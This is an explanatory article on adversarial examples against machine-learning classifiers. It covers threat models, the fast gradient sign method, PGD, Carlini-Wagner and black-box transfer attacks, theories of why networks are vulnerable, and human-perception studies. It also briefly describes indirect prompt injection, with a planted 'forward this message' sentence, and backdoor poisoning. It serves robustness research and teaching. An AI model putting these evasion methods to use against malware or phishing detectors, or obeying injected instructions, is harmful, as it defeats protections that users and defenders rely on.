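# How adversarial examples make deployed machine learning systems fail

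## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong output, while the correct answer stays the same. A common illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a picture of a panda. A network that names the animal in a picture gets the original right but gives the wrong name after a small, calculated change to the pixels, even though the two pictures look identical to people.

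Adversarial examples are best studied in images, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists attacks on speech recognition, video classification, malware detection and financial models. Security researchers call these evasion attacks.

### How a classifier reaches an answer

Most of the models in question are classifiers, which take an input written as a list of numbers and return one label from a fixed set. For a photograph, the numbers are brightness values, usually between 0 and 255, with three for each colour pixel. For an email, they might be word counts.

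The model first computes a score for each class and then picks the class with the highest score as its label. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) set out to evade two-class malware detectors that used a single score. These detectors labelled a file legitimate if it scored below zero and malicious otherwise. Modern networks usually rescale their scores so that they add up to 1, and the top score then serves as the model's confidence. An attacker who can change the label can often change the confidence as well.

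The gradient is the list of rates at which a score changes as each input number increases slightly. Suppose a picture has three pixels, and each added unit of brightness lowers the correct class's score by 0.02 at pixel 1, raises it by 0.01 at pixel 2 and lowers it by 0.03 at pixel 3. An attacker who knows these rates can lower the score by brightening pixels 1 and 3 and darkening pixel 2. Changing each pixel by eight units lowers the score by 0.48, if the rates stay constant over that range. Attacks on real networks use the same information for many thousands of input values at once.

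### The definition, and how to measure a change

Write f for the classifier, x for the original input, y for its correct label and δ for the change, or perturbation. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ y, the size of δ is at most ε, and y is still the correct label for x + δ.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this definition and notes that many papers also require the model to label the original input x correctly. In practice, researchers usually choose a small ε and assume that such a small change cannot alter the true class. Testing whether people agree requires experiments with human viewers.

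Two measures of the size of a change are common for images. The ℓ∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The three-pixel picture shows how they differ.

| Version | Pixel values | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Effect on the correct class's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 150, 200 | 0 | 0 | none |
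| A: every pixel pushed along the gradient | 108, 142, 208 | 8 | 13.9 | −0.48 |
| B: one pixel pushed harder | 100, 150, 212 | 12 | 12 | −0.36 |
| C: every pixel moved, directions picked at random | 108, 158, 192 | 8 | 13.9 | +0.16 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8 permits A but not B, while an ℓ2 budget of 13 permits B but not A. Papers usually divide budgets by the brightness range, 255, so a budget of 8 appears as 8/255, or about 0.03. ℓ2 distances depend on image size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and changing each by 8 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 3,100, while the ℓ∞ distance is still 8.

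At least the smallest budgets have a principled justification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an ordinary digital image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier's output should not depend on changes smaller than that. Larger budgets rest on the looser judgement that people will not notice the changes or will not care about them.

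A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy, for a fixed perturbation budget, is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Computing the true worst case would mean checking every perturbation within the budget, which Carlini and colleagues describe as usually intractable. Researchers instead run the strongest attacks they have, so a published robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

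Researchers disagree about how well these budgets reflect real attacks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that papers on defences have mostly studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it is close to any other input. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test, since a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument for deployed systems. An attacker who writes malware doesn't care how different the file looks as long as it still runs and does its damage. In other systems, as with images, an adversarial example produces a wrong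 output while the correct answer stays the same, and the size limit is mostly a convenient way to keep the correct answer from changing.

### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and is able to change.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an attack untargeted if it succeeds whenever the output differs from the true label y, and targeted if it succeeds only when the output is a label y* that the attacker chose beforehand. For a picture of a cat, "anything but cat" is an untargeted goal and "dog" is a targeted one. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same, and often only one direction of error is useful to the attacker. Malware authors, for example, want a harmful file classified as harmless and gain nothing from the opposite mistake. Biggio and colleagues observe that a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the boundary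 by shifting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker goes beyond the smallest change that works and aims for a wrong answer with a high score.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker does not know the model's inner workings but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box level between these two, and a "no-box" level for attackers without even direct access to the model. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) doubt that any attacker has zero knowledge. Someone attacking a classifier of animal pictures, for example, knows at least that it was trained on animal pictures. Such knowledge is often enough to obtain a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker can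 study freely. In a transfer attack, the attacker designs the attack on the surrogate and then uses it on the real target.

Researchers who test defences mostly assume the attacker has full knowledge. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands white-box attacks also withstands black-box ones, but the converse does not hold. Carlini and colleagues also call for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested, because existing attacks were tuned to existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness.

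The permitted change varies most from one application to the next. Gilmer and colleagues classify the possibilities by what the attacker must preserve. In the strictest case, the attacker is given an input and may change it only in ways nobody could notice. Under a looser rule, the change may be noticeable as long as the content is preserved. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes and the stream only has to evade the copyright filter. Other attackers don't have to stay close to an original input. Some need an input that looks unsuspicious, some need one that carries a certain payload, and some face no constraint at all.

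*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, concludes that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and cannot be compared directly across different ones. For example, if a white-box attacker who edits pixels succeeds 90% of the time, we can infer little about how often a stranger with a printed sticker would succeed.

### Neighbouring problems

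All classifiers make mistakes on some inputs, such as blurred photographs or unusual objects, but an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has searched for in order to cause a mistake. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker does not sample at random, so a good average on test data gives little assurance against an attack.

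Random noise disturbs a classifier much less than a calculated perturbation of the same size. The changes in row C of the table are as large as those in row A, but they partly cancel, and over many pixels random changes tend to add up to almost nothing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For one small network, perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) made every answer wrong, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. When they raised the noise to 1, which left the digits hardly readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right.

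Adversarial examples can also be text. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, added 100 words to a short spam message and repeated this 1,000 times. When the words were drawn at random from a dictionary, the filter SpamBayes accepted none of the messages as legitimate, though it was unsure about most. When they were drawn from a list of common English words, it accepted 943. A second filter, CRM114, let none of the messages through in either case.

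In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns, whereas an adversarial example works against a finished model that may have been trained on clean data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, a backdoor attack requires control both during training and when the model is in use. The attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the model an input with the same pattern. That input may look just like an adversarial example, but it works because of the earlier tampering.

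The last related attack targets language models, which take text as input and may act on it. An attacker can hide a sentence such as "forward this message to the following address" in a web page or a picture, and the model may follow it. Vassilev and colleagues list this separately, as indirect prompt injection. A person who looked closely could read and understand the planted sentence, whereas a perturbation that causes the same action contains no readable instruction.

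### Early history

The study of adversarial examples began with spam filters, though Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea back to work by Kearns and Li in 1988. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described how spammers beat statistical filters by inserting innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. It modelled the contest as a game in which every alteration carries a penalty for the spammer, so he stops before the email no longer sells his product. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly and showed how to learn enough about it to attack it. These early targets were linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence, and many researchers hoped that more complicated models would resist. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on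 a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files worked for only 0.025% of the files. The same year, they worked with Biggio and colleagues to show that an attacker who follows the gradient can easily evade such detectors. At the end of 2013, Szegedy and colleagues extended the work to deep neural networks, which have many layers. According to Biggio and Roli, they had set out to see what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a label, expecting visible changes to the objects or the background. The changes were almost invisible, and the paper named the altered images "adversarial examples". A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster way to make them.

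### Kinds of wrong output, and gross errors

What a successful attack produces depends on the job of the model. The following kinds of wrong output matter most in deployed systems.

- Substitution: the model returns one class in place of another, such as a speed limit for a stop sign.
- Disappearance: a detector, which locates objects in a scene, misses one that is really there (a hiding attack).
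- False appearance: a detector reports an object that does not exist (an appearing attack).
- Wrong measurement: the model returns a wrong quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle.
- Wrong routing: a model inside a larger system sends an input to the wrong next stage, for instance a file to a scanner meant for another file type.
- Attacker-chosen description or action: a model that answers in words, or operates other software, produces the text or command that the attacker wanted.

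Under the formal definition, all wrong labels count equally. An untargeted attack succeeds even if the model only mistakes one breed of terrier for another breed, as many people would. A gross error, which is a wrong output that an attentive person would not give for the same input, is more troubling. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, uses a similar idea when it describes models that "grossly misclassify" altered images.

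How bad a gross error is depends partly on how far the wrong label is in meaning from the correct one. The budget ε doesn't restrict that distance, because it limits only the change to the input. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, took randomly chosen photographs that the network AlexNet had recognised correctly and altered each one slightly until the network labelled it an ostrich.

An adversarial example can also make a network highly confident in its wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to mislabel 87% of the altered images, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. This matters because many systems send only doubtful cases to a person. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites built to steal passwords) that works this way. If such a detector wrongly clears a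 page with high confidence, the analysts never see it.

The harm an adversarial example causes depends on how the system's output is used, and a more absurd error isn't necessarily more harmful. Labelling a lorry as an ostrich does no harm in a private photo album, but a car that reads a 30 speed limit sign as an 80 may kill someone, even though the two signs have similar meanings.

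## Image classifiers: how a small change produces a confident wrong answer

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda picture. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. It classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the figure that gives these percentages.

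The change to the published panda image was too small to store in a standard PNG file, as *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out, so an attacker could not have uploaded that image. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a change an ordinary image file can store is enough. Its attack fooled Inception v3, a later Google network, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

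### One step along the gradient

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. For a classifier, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class. The panda image started with a loss of 0.55. Once the network gave "gibbon" a probability of 99.3%, at most 0.7% was left for "panda", so the loss was at least 4.96. An attacker uses the same method as training, but holds the network fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss.

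Write J(x, y) for the loss on picture x with correct label y, and g for its gradient, with one entry for each of the n pixel values. For a small perturbation δ,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation under this approximation gives

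x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It needs one backward pass through the network, the same computation that training performs on each example. For a targeted attack, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets beside the untargeted one, the attacker takes the loss for the chosen label t and steps downhill instead: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t)).

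The method does not use the size of each gradient entry. It changes a pixel with almost no influence as much as the most influential one, because an ℓ∞ limit restricts only the largest change to any pixel, not how many pixels change.

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A simple one-layer classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network mislabelled fewer, 89.4%, but with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the altered digits without difficulty, because the originals are nearly pure black and white.

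### Why many tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the model has n weights of average size m, changing every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. If the direction is instead random for each pixel and the weights are equal in size, the typical shift (one standard deviation) is only ε × m × √n.

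Take m = 0.001, ε = 8/255 and pictures of three common sizes.

| Picture | Values (n) | Shift, harmful signs | Typical shift, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.025 | 0.0009 |
| Small photograph, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.096 | 0.0017 |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 4.7 | 0.012 |

Suppose a two-class model's score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct class. A shift of 4.7 then divides the odds by about 112. If the model gave the correct class a probability of 99%, it now gives 47% and outputs the wrong label. Random noise of the same size changes the odds by about 1%.

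The argument assumes that the average weight does not shrink as the number of pixels grows. If a finer picture of the same panda came with proportionally smaller weights, ε × m × n would stay the same, so high dimension allows the effect but does not guarantee it.

### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

A deep network is only approximately linear, so its gradient changes as the picture changes. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the one-step method produced error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 (out of 255). Increasing the budget sixteenfold made the attack little more effective, probably because a direction computed at the original picture becomes unreliable far from it.

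The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Carlini and Wagner credit this idea to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who also warned in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) that attacks are possible without any access to the model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied the iterated attack as projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows.

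1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Move any value that has left the budget, or the valid brightness range, back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

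For example, a pixel might be 100 in the original image, with a budget of 8, a step of 2 and a random start at 103. If its gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If changes to other pixels have by then made the gradient negative, the next step lowers the value to 106, a correction the one-step method cannot make.

PGD is a hill-climbing search, so it may stop at a local maximum of the loss instead of the highest point. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points lay far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions, yet their losses were almost equal, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would find points with much higher loss. This is good evidence for using PGD as a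 test, though an isolated point with much higher loss could still exist.

PGD is highly effective against ordinary networks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran 100 steps of targeted PGD against a standard 50-layer network that classified 94.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 66.5% at a budget of 1/255, 3.7% at 3/255 and 0.7% at 5/255.

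### Searching for the smallest change

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round: they fixed the wrong label t and looked for the smallest change that produces it. Their attack minimises

size of δ + c · f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the network still is from answering t. Among the seven versions of f that they compared, the best was the highest score of any other class minus the score of t, with negative values counted as zero. If "cat" scores 12 and the chosen label "dog" scores 9, f is 3. Once "dog" draws level, f is zero and only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce.

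An attacker who wants a confident error keeps changing the image until the target class's score leads all others by a chosen margin, κ. If the target is "dog" and κ = 5, the search continues until the score for "dog" is five points above the next highest.

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to producing the wrong label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the search barely changes the picture and the attack fails. If it is too large, the search changes the picture more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner repeatedly halve the range of possible values to find the smallest one that works.

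Carlini and Wagner's use of raw scores instead of probabilities matters because small changes to a picture barely affect the probabilities when a network is very sure of the right answer. For a version of f built on probabilities, they measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original picture and one half near the adversarial example, so no single value of c works well at both points. The best and worst versions of f differed by a factor of three in the quality of the results, and the loss most common in earlier attacks did worst.

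The attack found targeted adversarial examples for every image tested. This included images given to networks protected by defensive distillation, which had appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

### Attacking a network without its gradients

All these methods need the gradient, which the owner of a commercial classifier does not publish. If the service returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by raising one pixel value slightly, submitting the picture, and seeing how the score changes. Inception v3 has 268,203 input values, so one full estimate would require about 268,000 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

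Searches that use fewer queries never estimate the whole gradient. Instead, the attacker can change many pixels at once and keep the changes that help. GenAttack does this by imitating natural selection. It randomly mutates a small population of altered pictures and keeps those that come closest to the wrong label. The code page *adversarial genattack* shows Inception labelling a picture of a squirrel as a parking meter after 74,171 queries, fewer than a third of what a single full gradient estimate would take, and offers a faster variant. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original, checking at each step that the label is still wrong.

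An attacker can also avoid querying the target by designing the perturbation on a surrogate model. The perturbation transfers to the target when both networks respond to similar directions, and the linear example shows that slight similarity can be enough. Suppose both models have 150,528 weights of size 0.001, and the signs of their weights match at 60% of the pixels, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A perturbation that shifts the surrogate's output by 4.7 pushes the target's output in the harmful direction at 60% of the pixels and in the opposite direction at 40%. The net shift is a fifth as large, or 0.94, which is still nearly 80 times the typical effect of random noise.

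Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and tested them on a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. They also combined twelve networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. The combination misclassified 87.9% of examples designed against one of the twelve, compared with 91.1% of examples designed against all twelve.

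Transfer is less reliable when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) describes targeted transfer on ImageNet as far less successful than untargeted transfer. Increasing Carlini and Wagner's margin κ helps, because an example well past the surrogate's boundary is more likely to cross the target model's boundary too.

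### How wrong the answers are

An attacker with full access to the network can choose which wrong label it gives. Carlini and Wagner tested this on handwritten digits by trying to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong digits. The attack always succeeded, but the hardest wrong digit required about three times as much change to the image as the easiest. The average ℓ2 distance from the original was 1.94 for the easiest, 3.47 for one picked at random and 6.03 for the hardest.

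Untargeted attacks often end at a close relative of the correct class. Ozbulak and colleagues examined 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between seven well-known networks, starting from 19,025 ImageNet photographs that all seven had classified correctly. In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the five that the network had already ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. (A count in the paper's text works out slightly higher, at 74.6%.)

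They then used ImageNet's hierarchy of classes to see how often the wrong label was in the same group as the right one. A wrong label is more likely to land in a large group by chance, so the last column below gives the share expected if the wrong label were drawn at random from the other 999 classes.

| Group | Classes in it | Wrong label in the same group | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
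| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Motor vehicles | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% |
| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Most of the successful attacks on dog pictures therefore only changed the breed. But 14,756 pictures of organisms, about one in ten, received a label from outside the organism branch. Pictures of mechanisms almost always received a label from outside their group, though 63.8% of the time the new label was still among the network's original top five. A network's second choice can be quite unrelated in meaning to its first.

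The percentages may not carry over to other settings. Ozbulak and colleagues used a PGD budget of 38/255, nearly five times the usual 8/255, to get enough examples that transferred, and they excluded examples that fooled only the surrogate. Still, an untargeted success rate on ImageNet overstates how often a network gives an absurd answer. This is little reassurance for a system with a few very different classes, where the nearest wrong answer may be the dangerous one.

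### The case for local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make training easier, but those components let small changes add up, as in the worked example. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity and pictured adversarial examples as rare pockets scattered among the correct answers.

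Several results support the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Purely linear models are vulnerable too. One that told threes from sevens with 1.6% error got 99% wrong when the images were altered with the fast gradient sign method. If adversarial examples instead lay in scattered pockets of the input space, it would be hard to explain why different networks so often agree on the same wrong class. And when Carlini and Wagner gradually changed original pictures into their adversarial versions, using 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, the score of the wrong class rose in nearly a straight line (the correlation was above 0.9).

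Strongly nonlinear models behave differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to patterns it has stored. It still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. But such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted attack could not fit even their training data well.

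Linearity cannot be the whole explanation. Mądry and colleagues found damaging perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture. Such perturbations would not work in a linear model. More importantly, linearity explains how small changes add up but not why a network gives so much weight to patterns that people cannot see.

### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that those patterns do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that the sign of f(x) tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an attacker changes every picture, within the budget, to make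 y · f(x) as low as possible.

Suppose an attacker can shift any feature by 1. A shape feature with an average of 2 falls to 1 and still indicates the correct class, but a faint texture with an average of 0.3 falls to −0.7 and now indicates the wrong one. Ordinary training favors both features because both improve accuracy, and it doesn't penalize reliance on the texture.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training photograph until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label. They kept that wrong label for training, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labeled a cat. They then trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

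On CIFAR-10, the new network scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random. Guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%, so the result suggests that the adversarial perturbations contained useful information and were not just quirks of the first network. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network that learned to match the visible content of the pictures to these labels would do worse than guessing, but the new network scored 43.7%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

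The new networks probably could not have scored so well unless the perturbations carried real information about the classes. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data will find the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues checked this by training five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. Adversarial examples from the original network more often fooled the designs that had learned more from those pictures.

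Not every adversarial example works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues measured the exceptions by training four more copies of a network from different random starts and checking whether each successful adversarial example also changed the copies' combined output. They classed an example as a "bug" of the original network if it hardly changed that output. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 64.3% of the successful examples at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. They also deliberately made examples that did not transfer and trained new networks on them under the wrong labels. These networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about what guessing would give. A random flip, crop, rotation or change of colour restored the correct label for 86% of these non-transferring examples.

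The features explanation therefore fits nearly all the examples at the budget most researchers use, but fewer than half at the smallest budget. Whether a network that relies on such features is making a mistake is partly a philosophical question. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats the features as more than accidents of one training set, and discusses whether they are real aspects of the world or artefacts.

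### Features that share neurons

A more recent explanation is based on how a network stores its features. A layer with n neurons has room for n features that do not affect one another, but it can hold many more if they overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. For instance, three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but fully activating one then registers as −0.5 on each of the others.

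This interference stays small on normal pictures because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with the "gibbon" feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the gibbon feature rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, even though the picture contains nothing like a gibbon.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in tiny networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. As they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to attack. Training on adversarial examples reduced the packing. They could not control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, and could only estimate it by training a second network to split the classifier's activity into separate features. The second network did this more accurately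 for versions of ResNet18 that resisted attack, which suggests that features overlap less in those versions. PGD examples also activated about 351 features in the last stage of the ordinary classifier, compared with 126 for clean pictures.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show most clearly that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples. They used an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class of any altered input exactly. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation size they tried. When it had fewer dimensions, PGD succeeded, and its perturbations closely matched those they had predicted from the overlaps between features. They could also control how often attacks transferred between networks by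 changing the correlations in the data. Networks trained on unrelated features arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. This rose to 98% when strong correlations forced the networks into the same arrangement.

The evidence is weaker for networks accurate enough to be useful. Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well overlaps in the final layer predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes. With two dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean pictures correctly. With ten dimensions, it classified 89.3% correctly, but the correlation fell to 0.16. Earlier layers may hold more overlapping features, but the main experiments did not test them. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

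Superposition and fragile features are partly compatible explanations. Gorton and Lewis can also account for the mislabelled-picture experiment. If a perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that happen to overlap, a new network can learn from the mixture. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a network with room to store every feature separately. If superposition is the main cause of the weakness, that network should be robust. If the fragile patterns are in the photographs themselves, it should still learn them, because they improve its accuracy. Nobody can yet run this test on a full-sized image classifier. For now, the features explanation has better evidence in realistic networks, and it implies that higher accuracy on ordinary pictures will not by itself remove the weakness.

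## The same images shown to people

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks rely on faint patterns that people ignore. If so, people should still correctly label images that fool a network. The definition of an adversarial example also assumes this, because the correct label for a photograph is in practice the one people give it. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested whether people do label these images correctly by showing them altered images.

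### Measuring shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still make their mistakes on entirely different images. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes fall on the same ones. Mark every answer right or wrong, and say that the observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. Then

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two observers with given accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If each is 95% accurate, both are right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the images and both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so chance agreement is 0.905. An observed agreement of 0.92 then gives κ = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Out of 1,000 images, each observer would get 50 wrong, and they would share 10 of those mistakes, compared with two or three by chance. Nearly all of the 92% agreement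 comes from images that both observers get right.

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, and it is useless when an attack succeeds every time. If a network gets every image wrong and a person gets 95% right, observed and chance agreement are both 5%, so κ is zero whatever the person saw. The measure therefore suits images that are hard for both observers. For attacked images, researchers more often count how many people choose the attacker's label.

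In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) applied error consistency to photographs distorted by blur, noise, low contrast and similar changes. Their data covered 65 combinations of distortion and strength, with four people naming objects from 16 categories in each. Because the strength of blur is hard to compare with the strength of noise, they ranked the conditions by how much each lowered human accuracy, and set aside those in which people were only guessing.

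People's errors matched other people's errors more closely than almost any model's did. Among the models, those trained on pictures paired with text were the most consistently similar to people. On moderately hard images, vision transformers, which compare distant parts of the image directly, matched people worst, although they were often the more accurate models. Convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small local filters, made more human-like errors on these images. On severely distorted images the order reversed, and under strong blur or noise the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. When several of the models misclassified a mildly distorted picture, they chose the same wrong label as people nearly as often as people did among themselves. No attacker designed these distortions, so the comparison cannot show how people respond to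 an attack.

### Brief glimpses

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer, so an attack on people has to be a transfer attack. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) used ten networks as the surrogate, each behind a filter that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations, with a budget of 32/255, pushed cats towards "dog" and vice versa, and did the same for spiders and snakes and for broccoli and cabbage. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt further processing, and pressed one of two buttons.

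A perturbation could cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see. To control for this, the researchers also added the same perturbation upside down, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its match with the picture. In tests on two networks that weren't used to create the perturbations, the upright versions fooled the networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of their answers.

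People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, though the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. The data appear to be the same, and the paper puts the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

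In another test, people had no correct option. They might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the attacker's label more often than chance. This is better evidence than the extra mistakes, because a picture merely harder to see should not favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was clear in people's quick answers but not statistically reliable in their slow ones.

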